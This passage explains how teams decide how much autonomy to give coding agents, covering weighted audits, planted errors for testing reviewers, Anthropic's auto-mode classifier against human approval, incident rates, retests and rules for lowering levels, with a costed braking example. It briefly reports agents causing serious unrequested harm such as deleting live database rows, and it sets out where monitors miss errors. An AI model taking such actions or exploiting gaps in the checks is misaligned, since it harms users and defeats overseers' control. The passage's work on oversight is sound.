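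Jarmak recommends auditing more heavily where a monitor is likely to miss errors, then weighting the results to match the real mix of work. Suppose an agent makes 900 routine changes and 100 difficult ones. Auditors find one error in 100 routine changes and ten in 50 difficult ones. The raw error rate is 11 in 150, or 7.3%, but the weighted rate is 2.9%:

**(900 × 1% + 100 × 20%) ÷ 1,000 = 2.9%**

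Audits find too few errors to show how good the reviewers are. If a sample contains two errors and the reviewer missed one, her chance of catching an error could be almost anything. Planted errors solve this because the team knows how many there are.

Anthropic used planted errors to justify a change of level. In August 2026, it made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for several subscription plans. In this mode, a program called a classifier checks the agent's actions, so the user doesn't have to approve commands. It blocks actions it flags as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment.

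To compare human approval with auto mode, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. Partway through, each saw a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers caught only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so using both checks would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%.

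The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also sells the product, so it has an interest in the result. The test provides no evidence about subtle errors in finished code, but the test does compare the new check directly with the one it replaces, which an acceptance rate can't do.

Incident rates by severity add evidence from real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic doesn't say how often it flagged each kind of session, so the rates across all sessions are unknown. If the system flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto-mode sessions, about six manual sessions and seven auto-mode sessions would contain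 such harm. For this reason, and because many users chose their own mode, this comparison is weaker than the one with planted errors.

After a model update, the team can repeat a fixed set of tests. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for recording how coding agents work, grants an agent a level for one class of task when it passes such a set, and withdraws the level automatically if the results are too poor after an upgrade. Yang and colleagues suggest building the set from a team's own past bugs. A small set reveals only large changes. If the old version found 40 of 50 bugs and the new one finds 35, the difference could be due to chance. So the team should also check the new version's work more closely for a while, even if it passes.

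### When to lower a level

Most of these schemes make it easier to lower a level than to raise it. *HAIF* lets any team member lower a level without formal approval. That is sensible, since needless review usually does less harm than a missed error.

A team that reacts to every small error will keep changing the level. An agent with an acceptable failure rate of 1% still has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 changes. *HAIF* therefore lowers the level after a single critical error, but waits for two bad cycles when the error rate is too high. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* suggests a cooling-off period to stop an agent from moving back and forth between levels.

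### One task from suggestion to full execution

Suppose the task is to change a threshold in the car's software, either the temperature at which the car writes a log entry or the speed at which the friction brakes take over. The figures follow the earlier invented example of 900 minor changes and 100 braking changes a year. A missed error costs 100 euros in logging and 50,000 euros in braking. A review takes six minutes for a logging change and an hour for a braking change, at 50 euros an hour.

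| Step | Logging threshold | Braking threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion to generation | A short trial with spot checks | Planted errors at both levels, independent tests and enough hours for review |
| Generation to full execution | 59 audited changes without an error, and a rollback that works | 2,995 audited changes without an error, or strict limits on the harm |
| Back to generation | An error rate above 5% in two successive periods, or a failed retest | Any braking error, or any model update until the team has retested |

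At the generation level, a person still approves every change, but she may catch a smaller share of errors when reviewing a finished change than when reviewing a single suggestion. If 5% of changes contain an error, each percentage point drop in the share she catches costs, on average, 5 cents per logging change and 25 euros per braking change. The team can therefore move the logging work to generation with little evidence.

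For braking, if generation saves two hours of an engineer's time, worth 100 euros, it pays only if the share of errors that reviewers find falls by less than four percentage points. If reviewers find about 90% of errors, the team would need to plant roughly 300 errors at each level to measure such a small difference. Few teams could do that, so most would have to rely partly on judgement and on tests written from the requirement.

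Full execution saves the cost of a review. If the review would have caught every error that the automatic checks missed, the highest failure rate at which skipping it still pays is:

**cost of a review ÷ loss per error**

This calculation allows a failure rate of 5% for logging and 0.1% for braking. The team makes 59 logging changes in less than four weeks but would need about 30 years to make 2,995 braking changes, and the model would change many times in that period. Since a braking error could injure someone, the company may also want a failure rate much lower than 0.1%.

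Even for logging, gathering the evidence may cost more than it saves. If a thorough audit takes an hour, 59 audits cost 2,950 euros, while skipping review saves 4,500 euros a year. But if a model update forces the team to repeat the audits within the year, the two rounds cost 5,900 euros, more than the team saves. Automatic retests would reduce that cost.

For braking, limiting the harm from an error helps more than waiting for a longer record. Suppose engineers establish that any threshold between 10 and 14 km/h is safe, and the software rejects values outside that range. A wrong value might then make the car jolt, but the brakes would still work safely. If this reduces the loss per error to 1,000 euros, the break-even failure rate rises to 5%, and 59 audited changes would be enough. The agent must not be able to change the limits, and a person should still approve any change to them.
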